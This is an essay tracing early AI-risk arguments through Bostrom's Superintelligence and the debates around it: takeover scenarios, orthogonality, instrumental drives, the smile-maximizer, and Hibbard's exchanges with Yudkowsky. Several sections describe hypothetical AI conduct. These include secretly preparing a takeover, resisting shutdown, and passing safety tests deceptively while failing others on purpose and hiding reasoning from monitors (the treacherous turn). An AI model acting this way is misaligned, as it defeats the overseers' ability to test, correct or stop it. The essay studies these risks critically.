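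Bostrom's conclusion becomes firmer as the book goes on. On page 82 he wrote that it "could easily go either way" whether two projects would undergo a medium takeoff at once, and on the next page he called the leader's victory in such a case "a serious possibility". By page 104 he considered it "likely" that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in a fast or medium takeoff, although the pages between contain no new evidence about how large a project's lead would be. Brundage thought the book "hardly settles the issue". He quoted Hanson's 2014 objection that intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no obvious way for one project to outpace the rest of the world.

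### Whether the leader could take over, and whether it would

A lead of several months may not be decisive, since rivals may still have armies, factories and computers. Governments could also intervene. Bostrom expected states to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. But he thought they might not notice in time, because AI research needs less visible equipment than a nuclear programme and officials might dismiss the subject as hype.

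In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a superintelligence with no equals could take control if it wanted to. He listed six "superpowers" that would help: improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. In his scenario, the AI would first improve itself, then prepare in secret, and act openly only when people could no longer stop it. It might also turn against the project that built it, so a project could build superintelligence first and still lose control of it.

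This argument is strong for an AI that already has these powers, but largely because of how they are defined. An AI has the superpower of inventing technology, for example, only if it is substantially better at this than the rest of civilisation combined, so it is not surprising that it could defeat everyone else. It is harder to determine how far short of that level an AI could fall and still win, and the chapter doesn't establish this.

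Bostrom treated using a decisive advantage as a separate step from gaining one. His main historical case was the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have been able to dominate the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, but Stalin rejected it. The United States did not form a singleton by force or by agreement.

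Bostrom gave several reasons why people hold back from seizing power. They rarely risk everything they have for a small chance of much more, and many accept moral limits. They can't be sure how an attempt would turn out. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Conquest is also expensive and bloody. A superintelligence might want unlimited resources, foresee the result more clearly, act as a single agent and win without spending or losing much.

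These differences show that an AI might lack our reasons for restraint, but its designers could also give it limited aims or an aversion to risk. Bostrom recognised this gap when he wrote that "'could' is different from 'would'", and he turned to an AI's goals in the next chapter. He reframed the early fear of a takeover by one AI by supporting it with historical leads and a separate argument about motives.

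### Nanotechnology as a route to power

An AI that is only software needs some way to act on the physical world. Many early writers expected it to use molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things with atomic precision using tiny machines. Drexler had popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s. It was central to Yudkowsky's early essays, and one of his posts in the 2008 debate is called "Total Nano Domination". Nanotechnology was also prominent in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, where he listed its deliberate misuse separately from badly programmed superintelligence. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom still named AI and molecular nanotechnology as breakthroughs that could each give one agency a decisive lead.

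In *Superintelligence*, nanotechnology is mainly something an AI would invent after becoming superintelligent. Box 6 (p. 98) takes its takeover scenario from a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008. In the scenario, an AI uses the internet, commercial laboratories and an unwitting human helper to obtain its first tools for molecular manufacturing. Bostrom told readers not to fixate on the details. The scenario supports his general claim that a superintelligence would not need a robot body, because it could get people to do the physical work.

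Bostrom also described ways to gain power without new weapons. A superintelligence might manipulate financial markets, capture political processes or hack into existing weapons, though he thought these methods might be "unnecessarily slow" compared with molecular machines. So nanotechnology is one route among several, but it accounts for much of the expected speed of a takeover. He argued that a superintelligence could probably find a faster plan than any that humans think of, so a workable human plan shows only the minimum of what is possible. If molecular manufacturing proved impossible or very slow to develop, an AI would depend on human factories and workers for longer, and people would have more time to respond. The book presented nanotechnology, previously seen as a rival source of world domination, as one of the tools an AI might use to achieve it.

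### Losing control through competition

Other early arguments involved no takeover. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought competition would gradually remake any mind that wanted to survive. In a passage that Hanson quoted with approval in a May 2000 email, Moravec argued that even immortal beings would have to change "in directions not of your own choosing", because their competitors would keep improving. On this view, people could lose control of the future even if nobody built a machine with bad goals.

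The economic version came from Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article in the magazine *Extropy*. He supposed that scientists learn to scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone understands intelligence well enough to program it from scratch. He called such a model an upload, and later writers usually call it an emulation. Because an upload is software, it can be copied, and each copy starts work with all the skills of the original.

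Hanson gave the example of an upload who is a contract lawyer. She agrees to make a copy if the copy could repay a loan for its computer and body and still earn enough to find life worth living. She can keep making copies until wages in contract law fall to the lowest level she will accept. It takes only a few such uploads to push wages down. Lawyers who want more money lose their work, and a large share of all contract lawyers may end up as copies of one person.

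Hanson expected the same process to change what minds value. Uploads willing to work hard for little money would multiply, and so would those who saw the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. In the long run, selection would favour whichever values brought the best return on investment. Human evolution is too slow to keep up with modern economic change, but uploads could reproduce as quickly as factories could build their hardware.

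The scenario excited Hanson, and he argued against delaying it because total wealth would rise and anyone with varied investments could stop working and still get richer. He thought uploads would be unlikely to seize that property if they lived and traded under the same institutions as everyone else, just as short people don't unite to kill tall people. Even so, he expected people who were not copied to own a shrinking share of the world's wealth and become "a rich but marginalized lineage".

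Bostrom took a darker view of selection in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). *What is a Singleton?* refers readers to that paper for its analysis of evolutionary paths that end in dystopia. To avoid them, Bostrom proposed a singleton, a single ruling power that could change which traits helped a mind survive and multiply. Several years later, his book presented such a power as the likely form of a different kind of lost control.

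### The multipolar case in *Superintelligence*

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* examines "multipolar" outcomes, in which several superintelligent powers compete after the takeoff. Bostrom credited Hanson with pioneering work on this kind of economy and closely followed his argument that once people could copy workers cheaply, wages would fall, perhaps below what a human needs to live. Bostrom compared human workers to horses in the United States, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them.

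Unlike horses, people own capital. Owners of capital have long received about 30 per cent of the world's income, and this share would approach 100 per cent if machines did all the work. Bostrom therefore agreed with Hanson that humans could become extremely rich, even if nobody had worked out how to control AI. But machines might earn higher returns than human investors and come to own nearly everything, and people without savings would depend on charity or the state.

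Whether humans would keep even a small share depends on property rights. Hanson's comparison with short and tall people is only partly reassuring, because those groups have similar abilities and need each other. Uploads that thought hundreds of times faster than humans might have little need for humans. They would still need secure property among themselves, which gives them some reason not to start seizing it. Bostrom allowed that machines might find ways to transfer human wealth to themselves, and thought this could happen very quickly by human standards.

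Bostrom also asked whether an economy of uploads would be good for its workers. Hanson had reasoned that uploads who chose to make many poor copies must prefer that to having one rich copy. Bostrom pointed out that employers would copy the most productive minds, and nobody knew whether those would be happy. Minds might later hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until nothing conscious remained, a result he called "a Disneyland without children".

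Bostrom **kept** the argument that competition could make humans lose control of the future, and he added more about consciousness and welfare. He gave this argument much less weight than the danger from a single AI. The chapter on competing machines takes up 26 of the book's roughly 260 pages of main text, and the preface, which outlines the book's argument, mentions an agent with a decisive advantage but not a world of competing machines. One reason he gave for studying such a world was to test whether rival superintelligences might keep each other in check, so the chapter is partly a criticism of that proposed safeguard.

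The last part of the chapter returns to the singleton. Bostrom suggested that a second breakthrough, such as a move from emulations to self-improving AI, could give one power the decisive lead that nobody had gained the first time. Research might by then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so a lead of a few days could be enough. He added that this effect would disappear if ideas also spread that much faster. Hanson had based his case against a single winner on the spread of ideas.

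## Why a capable machine need not share human goals

A superintelligence that could take over the world might have no wish to do so. In chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people should not count on this. His argument adds three premises to the claim that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage:

- Intelligence does not fix final goals, so a very capable machine could want almost anything.
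- Most final goals make the same means useful, including survival, stable goals and more resources.
- A machine that pursued those means with enough power would endanger humans, who might get in its way and whose bodies and surroundings it could use.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If someone saves money to travel, travel is the final goal and money is the instrumental one.

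All three premises are older than the book. Yudkowsky did much to spread them, but he at first believed that intelligence would lead to good goals.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to find the right morality by itself. He reasoned that if some things are truly worth doing, a superintelligence would discover them more reliably than people could and then do them, and if nothing is worth doing, it doesn't matter what the machine does. Either way, people would lose nothing by building it quickly. Goertzel, who knew him mostly online in those years, thought he seemed "more excited than frightened" by the prospect.

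This reasoning assumes that a mind that knows what is right will want to do it. It also leaves out the possibility that some things matter to humans but not to every possible mind.

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008. Around 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, at first as a precaution in case no universal one existed for it to find. He gave up his old view gradually, and wrote *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) partway through the change. In it he treated good goals as something programmers have to design, but he also took some comfort in how unlike us a machine would be. A person who gets punched wants to hit back because evolution built that impulse into people. An AI would have no such impulse unless someone gave it one, although it might still retaliate if that served its goals.

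By 2008, in his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky was using the difference between AI and human minds mainly as a warning. Bostrom quotes a passage from the chapter about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a giant alien insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that an alien would find her attractive because they did. Bostrom adds that an AI could have stranger motives than any alien, because an alien would at least have evolved, as humans did.

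### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom separated intelligence from motive in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He thought a superintelligence could willingly serve humanity, or could care only about something arbitrary, such as making paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general claim the "orthogonality thesis". It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

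Bostrom allowed for some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that his paper called these constraints "weak" but his book doesn't. It argues that, strictly speaking, the exceptions defeat the thesis because they rule out vast numbers of combinations of intelligence and goals. This is a fair point about the wording, but it does little to reduce the danger. Bostrom's argument requires only that a highly intelligent machine could hold and keep some harmful goals, and making paperclips is neither too complicated for such a machine nor self-defeating.

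A more serious objection comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If a superintelligence understood those truths, it might have to act on them, as the young Yudkowsky expected. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume offered one way to resist this conclusion, because he held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Armstrong's defence of the thesis, *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, also compares it with Hume's view.

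Bostrom suggested that a capable machine need not share human goals even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might also become highly intelligent without ever acquiring them, or have a mind so alien that it contained nothing like a belief or a desire.

Bostrom then considered a case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, but pointed out that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, for example by booking all his painful dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine that failed to grasp moral truths might be irrational in some deep sense and still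 be very good at making plans.

This answers the claim that intelligence *must* bring morality, though largely because Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. J. Storrs Hall thought the two might still tend to occur together in machines that people actually build, and cited the lower crime rate among people with high IQs. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this correlation may depend on human brains and societies. They wrote that a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without being honest, modest or open to moral argument.

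*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post on this part of the book, found little difference between Bostrom's 2012 and 2014 arguments. This is true of the main line of reasoning, and Bostrom **kept** the thesis. But he moved the discussion of Hume, Parfit and moral facts from the main text of the 2012 paper to the book's endnotes (pp. 279–280), where readers could easily miss the replies to the most obvious philosophical objection.

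He also became more confident about which goals a machine is likely to have. In 2012 he wrote that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi was "probably technically easier" to build than one with human values. In the book he called it "in fact technically a lot easier" (p. 116). His reason is that a program can count digits far more easily than it can measure human flourishing or justice, so a programmer in a hurry might choose the simple goal. He had warned in a footnote to the paper that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to build. No note to chapter 7 repeats the warning, although the text still says "in principle".

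### The same means for different ends

Omohundro argued that much of a machine's behaviour would be predictable even if final goals can vary so widely. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) identified "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example was a robot built only to play chess. In the conference talk published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he warned that such a robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. Even without a fear of death, the robot would have a reason to resist, because it can't play chess while it is off.

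Having a goal does not by itself give a machine a reason to preserve itself. Self-preservation is common because being switched off usually makes a machine's goal less likely to be reached. Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if someone switches it off. Staying on raises its chance by 80 percentage points, so it will resist being switched off unless resisting lowers its chance by more than that. But if its owners plan to replace it with a machine that has the same goal and the same 90 per cent chance, it gains nothing by surviving.

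LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* distinguishes two sets of drives in Omohundro's work. The earlier set, from a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, is efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The 2008 paper has a longer list, which overlaps heavily with the five "convergent instrumental values" in Bostrom's chapter 7. Omohundro's "utility function" is a rule that scores each outcome by how strongly the system prefers it.

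| Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2014 | Bostrom's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | Matters less to software that can copy itself |
| Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity | More basic than survival, with four kinds of exception |
| Self-improvement and rationality | Cognitive enhancement | Useful only where better thinking repays its cost |
| Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | Covers better technology of every kind |
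| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | Potentially unlimited for an agent without rivals |
| Preventing counterfeit utility | Not among the five | Chapter 8 discusses machines that seize their own reward signal |

Bostrom called Omohundro's papers "pioneering" but rejected the word "drive" because he thought it suggested an inner pull, like hunger, that willpower can sometimes resist (note 8, p. 280). He gave the example of filing a tax return. Most people have good reason to file, since not filing would interfere with many other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The same note appears almost word for word in his 2012 paper.

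Bostrom's complaint applies more to the associations of the word "drive" than to Omohundro's definition. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro compared the tendencies to human and animal drives, but he derived them from expected utility and called them "instrumental subgoals". The change of name still helps readers notice the goal and the situation that make a means useful. If either changes, the reason for pursuing the means may disappear.

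Bostrom added that his treatment differed from Omohundro's in "more substantial ways", without listing them. One difference is over rationality. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to turn their goals into consistent utility functions and to behave more and more like the rational agents of economics. A standard argument for consistency is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose probabilities don't fit together, by offering bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom replied that an agent who expects never to meet such a bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, may have little reason to remove every inconsistency.

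Bostrom also gave more space to exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that others will trust its promises, or because others care what its goals are. It might want to become a different kind of agent, as a person may want to become more compassionate. Or it might delete part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than its small chance of mattering justifies. An agent may also not need to be clever if it has good advisers. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of a creature that stops needing intelligence. Its larva attaches to a rock and then digests part of its own brain.

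Bostrom argued that even a machine that cared only about one small region of space could have reason to acquire distant resources. It could use them to build defences for that region, or computers to plan for it. Once it could build self-copying space probes, one successful launch would give it access to much of the universe, so even a tiny benefit might make the launch worthwhile. Bostrom limited this conclusion to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and admitted that other powerful agents, or uncertainty about whether any exist, could change the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

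Many people found even the chess robot hard to accept. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remembered audience members standing up, "red in the face", at his older lectures. On the forums, some readers doubted the premise because few people try to gather unlimited resources, even as a means to something else. Bostrom replies that people lack the technology to gather and use resources on that scale, while a superintelligence might have it. This explains some of the difference, but people also have many competing goals and are often satisfied with enough. The premise is therefore strongest for a machine that maximises a single open-ended goal.

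Mark Waser, another AI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligent agents tend towards ethical behaviour because cooperation benefits them. If so, this convergence would make machines safer. But an agent benefits from cooperation only while others have something to offer or can retaliate, and a machine with a decisive strategic advantage might need nobody's help. Waser's argument is more reassuring in a world of many competing machines.

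Bostrom kept the central idea of Omohundro's drives, but renamed it and made it depend more explicitly on an agent's goals and circumstances.

### From useful resources to human extinction

In a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky warned that if programs were designed to make themselves more powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. Bostrom's 2003 paper described a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not hate you to harm you, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

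Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* follows the same reasoning and mentions humans' "conveniently located atoms" (p. 116). An AI whose goal is to calculate pi has reason to acquire matter and energy without limit and to remove threats to itself. Humans could be both raw material and a threat, and they need food, air and land that the machine could use for something else. Bostrom concluded that humanity could easily become extinct, and quickly. He **kept** this argument but placed it after several chapters on how a machine might gain so much power.

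Goertzel accepted that the argument has some logical basis but complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discussed a possible disaster as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thought the danger was specific to machines designed to maximise a reward.

Bostrom's wording on page 116 partly defends him against the first complaint. He wrote that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours and "would likely" have reason to seek resources. He admitted that the reasoning had "loose ends", and the chapter's title, "Is the default outcome doom?", is a question. But a conclusion that depends on several likely steps can still be unlikely. A reader who gave each of three steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all three together only a 34 per cent chance.

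The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which minds are possible, so it can't show which ones people are likely to build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one defence of the thesis argues against only the extreme view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. Someone could reject that view and still expect most machines to have goals close to those their makers intended.

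Bostrom's best argument that a capable machine is likely to lack human goals is the one he expanded in *Superintelligence*, that simple goals are easier to build in. It applies well to a programmer who writes a goal directly into a seed AI, but less clearly to large language models, whose developers shape their behaviour by training them on human writing and human judgements. Such training might produce something closer to human values than the goal of calculating the digits of pi, or it might produce only the behaviour that the trainers reward.

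### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argued on pages 116–119 that developers could not make sure a sufficiently intelligent machine was friendly by running it in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Good behaviour during the test is a convergent instrumental goal, so an unfriendly AI would behave as well as a friendly one to keep its developers from changing it or switching it off.

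He called the resulting pattern the "treacherous turn". A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it starts pursuing its real goal without warning. Before then, it might fail difficult tests on purpose so that its developers underestimate it. It might also disguise its reasoning if it suspected that they were monitoring its internal workings.

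Passing a test of friendliness would prove little if an unfriendly AI were clever enough to pass it too. Suppose the testers initially think an AI is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and that a friendly one always passes. If an unfriendly AI would pass only one time in ten, a pass raises the chance that the AI is friendly from 50 to 91 per cent. If an unfriendly AI would pass every time, the chance stays at 50 per cent, however often the testers repeat the test.

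Bostrom thought that experience with weaker machines would tempt developers to trust a more capable one. He imagined decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots had occasional fatal accidents but became safer with each improvement in their intelligence. People who predicted disaster would repeatedly be wrong. Developers would then expect a smarter machine to be safer too, even if, unlike the earlier ones, it could understand that it was being tested.

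An AI can deceive its developers even if it does not care about its own survival. In one of Bostrom's variations, the AI expects its developers to replace it with a system that has a similar goal, so it deliberately malfunctions in a way that seems to teach them something reassuring and leads them to trust the next system more. In another, an AI that wants to please its sponsor works hard and honestly until it becomes clever enough to find an easier and more disturbing way to satisfy that goal.

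Parts of this argument are older than the book. Bostrom's 2012 paper ends with a machine that cooperates with humans while cooperation helps it calculate pi. If it later expects to calculate more digits by destroying them, its behaviour takes a "sinister turn". That passage is about a change of circumstances and doesn't mention deceiving testers. In note 4 to chapter 8, Bostrom credits Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter with the related point that a control measure can seem to work in one setting and fail disastrously in another, which can happen without any intention to deceive. In his notes to these pages, he cites nobody for the idea of an AI that deliberately passes its tests. He **reframed** the earlier warnings by combining them with this strategic motive and naming the pattern.

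Testing still has some use under this argument. In a note to chapter 9, Bostrom accepted that bad behaviour during development would reveal a problem, although good behaviour would not rule one out. An AI also has to work out that it should hide its intentions before it can do so. Bostrom called this moment "the conception of deception" and thought the AI would be vulnerable then, because that first thought would not be hidden (p. 282). Developers who continuously recorded the machine's reasoning might catch the thought, if they could recognise it.

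## From the smile-maximizing AI to perverse instantiation

A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi would be dangerous because that goal doesn't include people. Several early writers thought a machine could be just as dangerous if its makers had tried to give it a kind goal. They often debated this using the example of a machine that makes people smile, which Bostrom also used in *Superintelligence*.

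### Hibbard's plan for machines that love people

The example began as a serious plan in Hibbard's (2001) *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*. Hibbard rejected controlling machines with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

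Hibbard proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as rewards.

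Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If five people score 8 out of 10 and a sixth scores 2, the average is 7, and it rises to 8 when the sixth person dies. His model for the machine was a mother, who values each of her children and gives her energy to whichever one needs it. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values that served its own interests.

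### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky attacked the plan on the SL4 list in May 2003. He wrote that a happiness drug would meet the machine's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it could replace people with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the resulting fight, an early hint of the treacherous turn. Hibbard answered the next day that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world rather than just reacting to a stimulus, and that this model would connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and useful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

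The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter quoted Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained on smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

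In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. In an email of 5 June, Hibbard added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognised human expressions better than people do.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiling person from a tiny picture of a smile. Any computer can tell two digital photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but no photograph contains a label marking it as a good example of happiness. The AI has to infer a rule from the examples people give it, and that rule may differ from the one they intended.

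Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* explained the problem by counting the possible rules for sorting images into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules.

A much smaller image shows why examples can't determine which rule is right. A black-and-white image with four pixels has 16 possible versions, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them into two groups. If a teacher labels ten of the 16, then 2^6, or 64, of those ways agree with every label and differ only on the six unlabeled images. To pick one, the learner needs a preference among rules, called an inductive bias. A more intelligent learner won't necessarily have the same bias as its teacher.

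Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army that may not be true and whose source he could not find. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 of forest without them. It then sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

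A smile detector could fail in a similar way. Its training pictures might include smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, but not molecular smiley faces, because nobody could make them yet. A rule that counts such faces as smiles fits the training pictures as well as a rule that doesn't. Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because they judge new cases by their own values without noticing. He mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece would not teach an AI whether switching it off was murder, because no ancient Greek had faced the question.

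Hibbard replied to the emailed version of this argument on 15 June 2006. He pointed out that people agree about most classifications, since otherwise they could not understand each other, and argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. On 7 June he had already withdrawn the idea of a permanent detector and asked Yudkowsky to criticise a 2004 version, in which the machine would keep learning from people's agreement what happiness is. Yudkowsky thought this version had the same flaw, because the machine might manufacture molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

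Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to consider a stronger version of the plan, in which the AI would recognise emotions as accurately as any person, give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it gained nothing by killing anyone. Yudkowsky called these changes "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and did not work through them. He had explained earlier that he chose Hibbard, out of many researchers who had made similar mistakes, because Hibbard had published the idea in a journal and the book's editors wanted named examples. That was a reasonable way to choose an example, but it left Hibbard's later proposal largely untested.

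Hibbard was probably right about ordinary recognition, since AI systems that learn from large amounts of human writing and many human judgements agree with people about most everyday categories. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger when a machine searches for whatever scores highest. A detector that misjudged one image in a billion would sort photographs very well, but a powerful machine looking for the highest score might find that one image and copy it endlessly. So accuracy on ordinary examples is not enough to make the plan safe. Whether the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny faces depends on which rule it had learned and whether people could still correct it.

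### Real smiles by unwanted means

Near the end of "Magical Categories", Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard's detector counted exactly what Hibbard himself would call a smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own nanotechnology, Yudkowsky wrote, it would rip off your face, "wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* (p. 120) is of this kind. The AI's final goal is "Make us smile", and Bostrom has it "paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles". A better smile detector would keep the AI from making molecular faces but not from paralysing people, because their faces really would be smiling. The programmers wanted people to smile because they were happy, but left happiness out of the goal.

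Paralysis also satisfies the goal better than the usual methods. If good jokes made everyone smile for an hour a day, paralysis would produce 24 times as much smiling. According to a summary of the chapter published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, people think of jokes first because their biases filter out the horrible options, while an AI may have no such filter.

Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that an AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Perverse instantiation* cites the book for the term. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to this part of the book for an online reading group, traces the idea back to stories about genies and King Midas, and finds it applied to AI by 1947 in the story "With Folded Hands". Muehlhauser and Helm quote Minsky's 1984 warning that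 the more methods we let a servant choose from, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. Minsky added that our goals are themselves ambiguous, so we can't always prevent accidents by stating our wishes more clearly.

Changing the AI's goal to block a method the programmers have thought of leaves it free to find another. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the programmers instead ask it to make people happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

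Muehlhauser and Helm had tried a similar series of goals in 2012, using moral theories instead of simple commands. They imagined a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. The genie imposes one set of moral principles on the whole universe. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If it is to minimise human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone.

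Satisfying people's desires, a goal that seems safer, is difficult because each person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict. The genie could avoid both problems by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Chalmers's warning against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

These examples show that several attractive goals have terrible solutions, but they don't prove that every goal does. Bostrom's reader has to infer that a goal without an obvious flaw may have one nobody has noticed, which is reasonable when a mistake would be permanent. Grace lists permanence as one feature of what Bostrom called a "malignant" failure, which involves human extinction and allows no second attempt. Another feature is that the project must first have succeeded at almost everything else, since a badly built AI would more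 likely do very little.

Bostrom took the case in which the smile-maximizing AI's detector works, called it "perverse instantiation", and included it in a general list of failures. His version is easier to defend against Hibbard than the version with tiny faces, because it doesn't require a superintelligence to be wrong about what a smile is.

### Understanding a goal and sharing it

Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence may understand perfectly well that its programmers did not want paralysed faces (p. 121). But its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would use information about their intentions only if that helped it produce smiles.

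Yudkowsky had given Hibbard much the same answer in 2006. People imagine an AI that receives its code as instructions, checks it and hands it back if something is wrong. But Yudkowsky wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so it has no separate wish to correct a mistake in its goals, and Bostrom kept this argument.

By 2013 its defenders on LessWrong had added that programmers have to give a seed AI its goals while it is still too simple to understand human intentions. The programmers could tell it to adopt better goals once it was clever enough to work out what those were, but they would have to code that instruction too, along with a test of which goals are better. They could get the test wrong, and they would have to write it before they had a superintelligence to help them.

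Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), published a few months before *Superintelligence*, made the most developed opposing case. It criticised Omohundro, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Among other things, it disputed Muehlhauser's suggestion that an AI programmed to maximise happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, and found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it had the same idea.

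Loosemore's main argument was that an intelligent machine would contradict itself if it knew its reasoning was fallible but treated its conclusions as beyond question. Such a machine would know that its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it has to cut its reasoning short when it runs out of time or computing power. Suppose its programmers say that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip conflicts with what they intended and so must result from a design error. The disaster follows only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore called the assumption that a machine would treat its conclusions as beyond question the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

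This is a good objection to a machine that *believes* people want a dopamine drip, but it works less well against Bostrom's smile-maximizer. When the programmers complain, that machine learns something about their wishes, but not that fewer people are smiling. It could doubt its reasoning, recheck the plan, and still correctly conclude that paralysis produces the most smiles. The complaint is evidence of an error only if the machine's goal refers to what the programmers intended, as in the "Do What I Mean" goals that Yudkowsky had also discussed.

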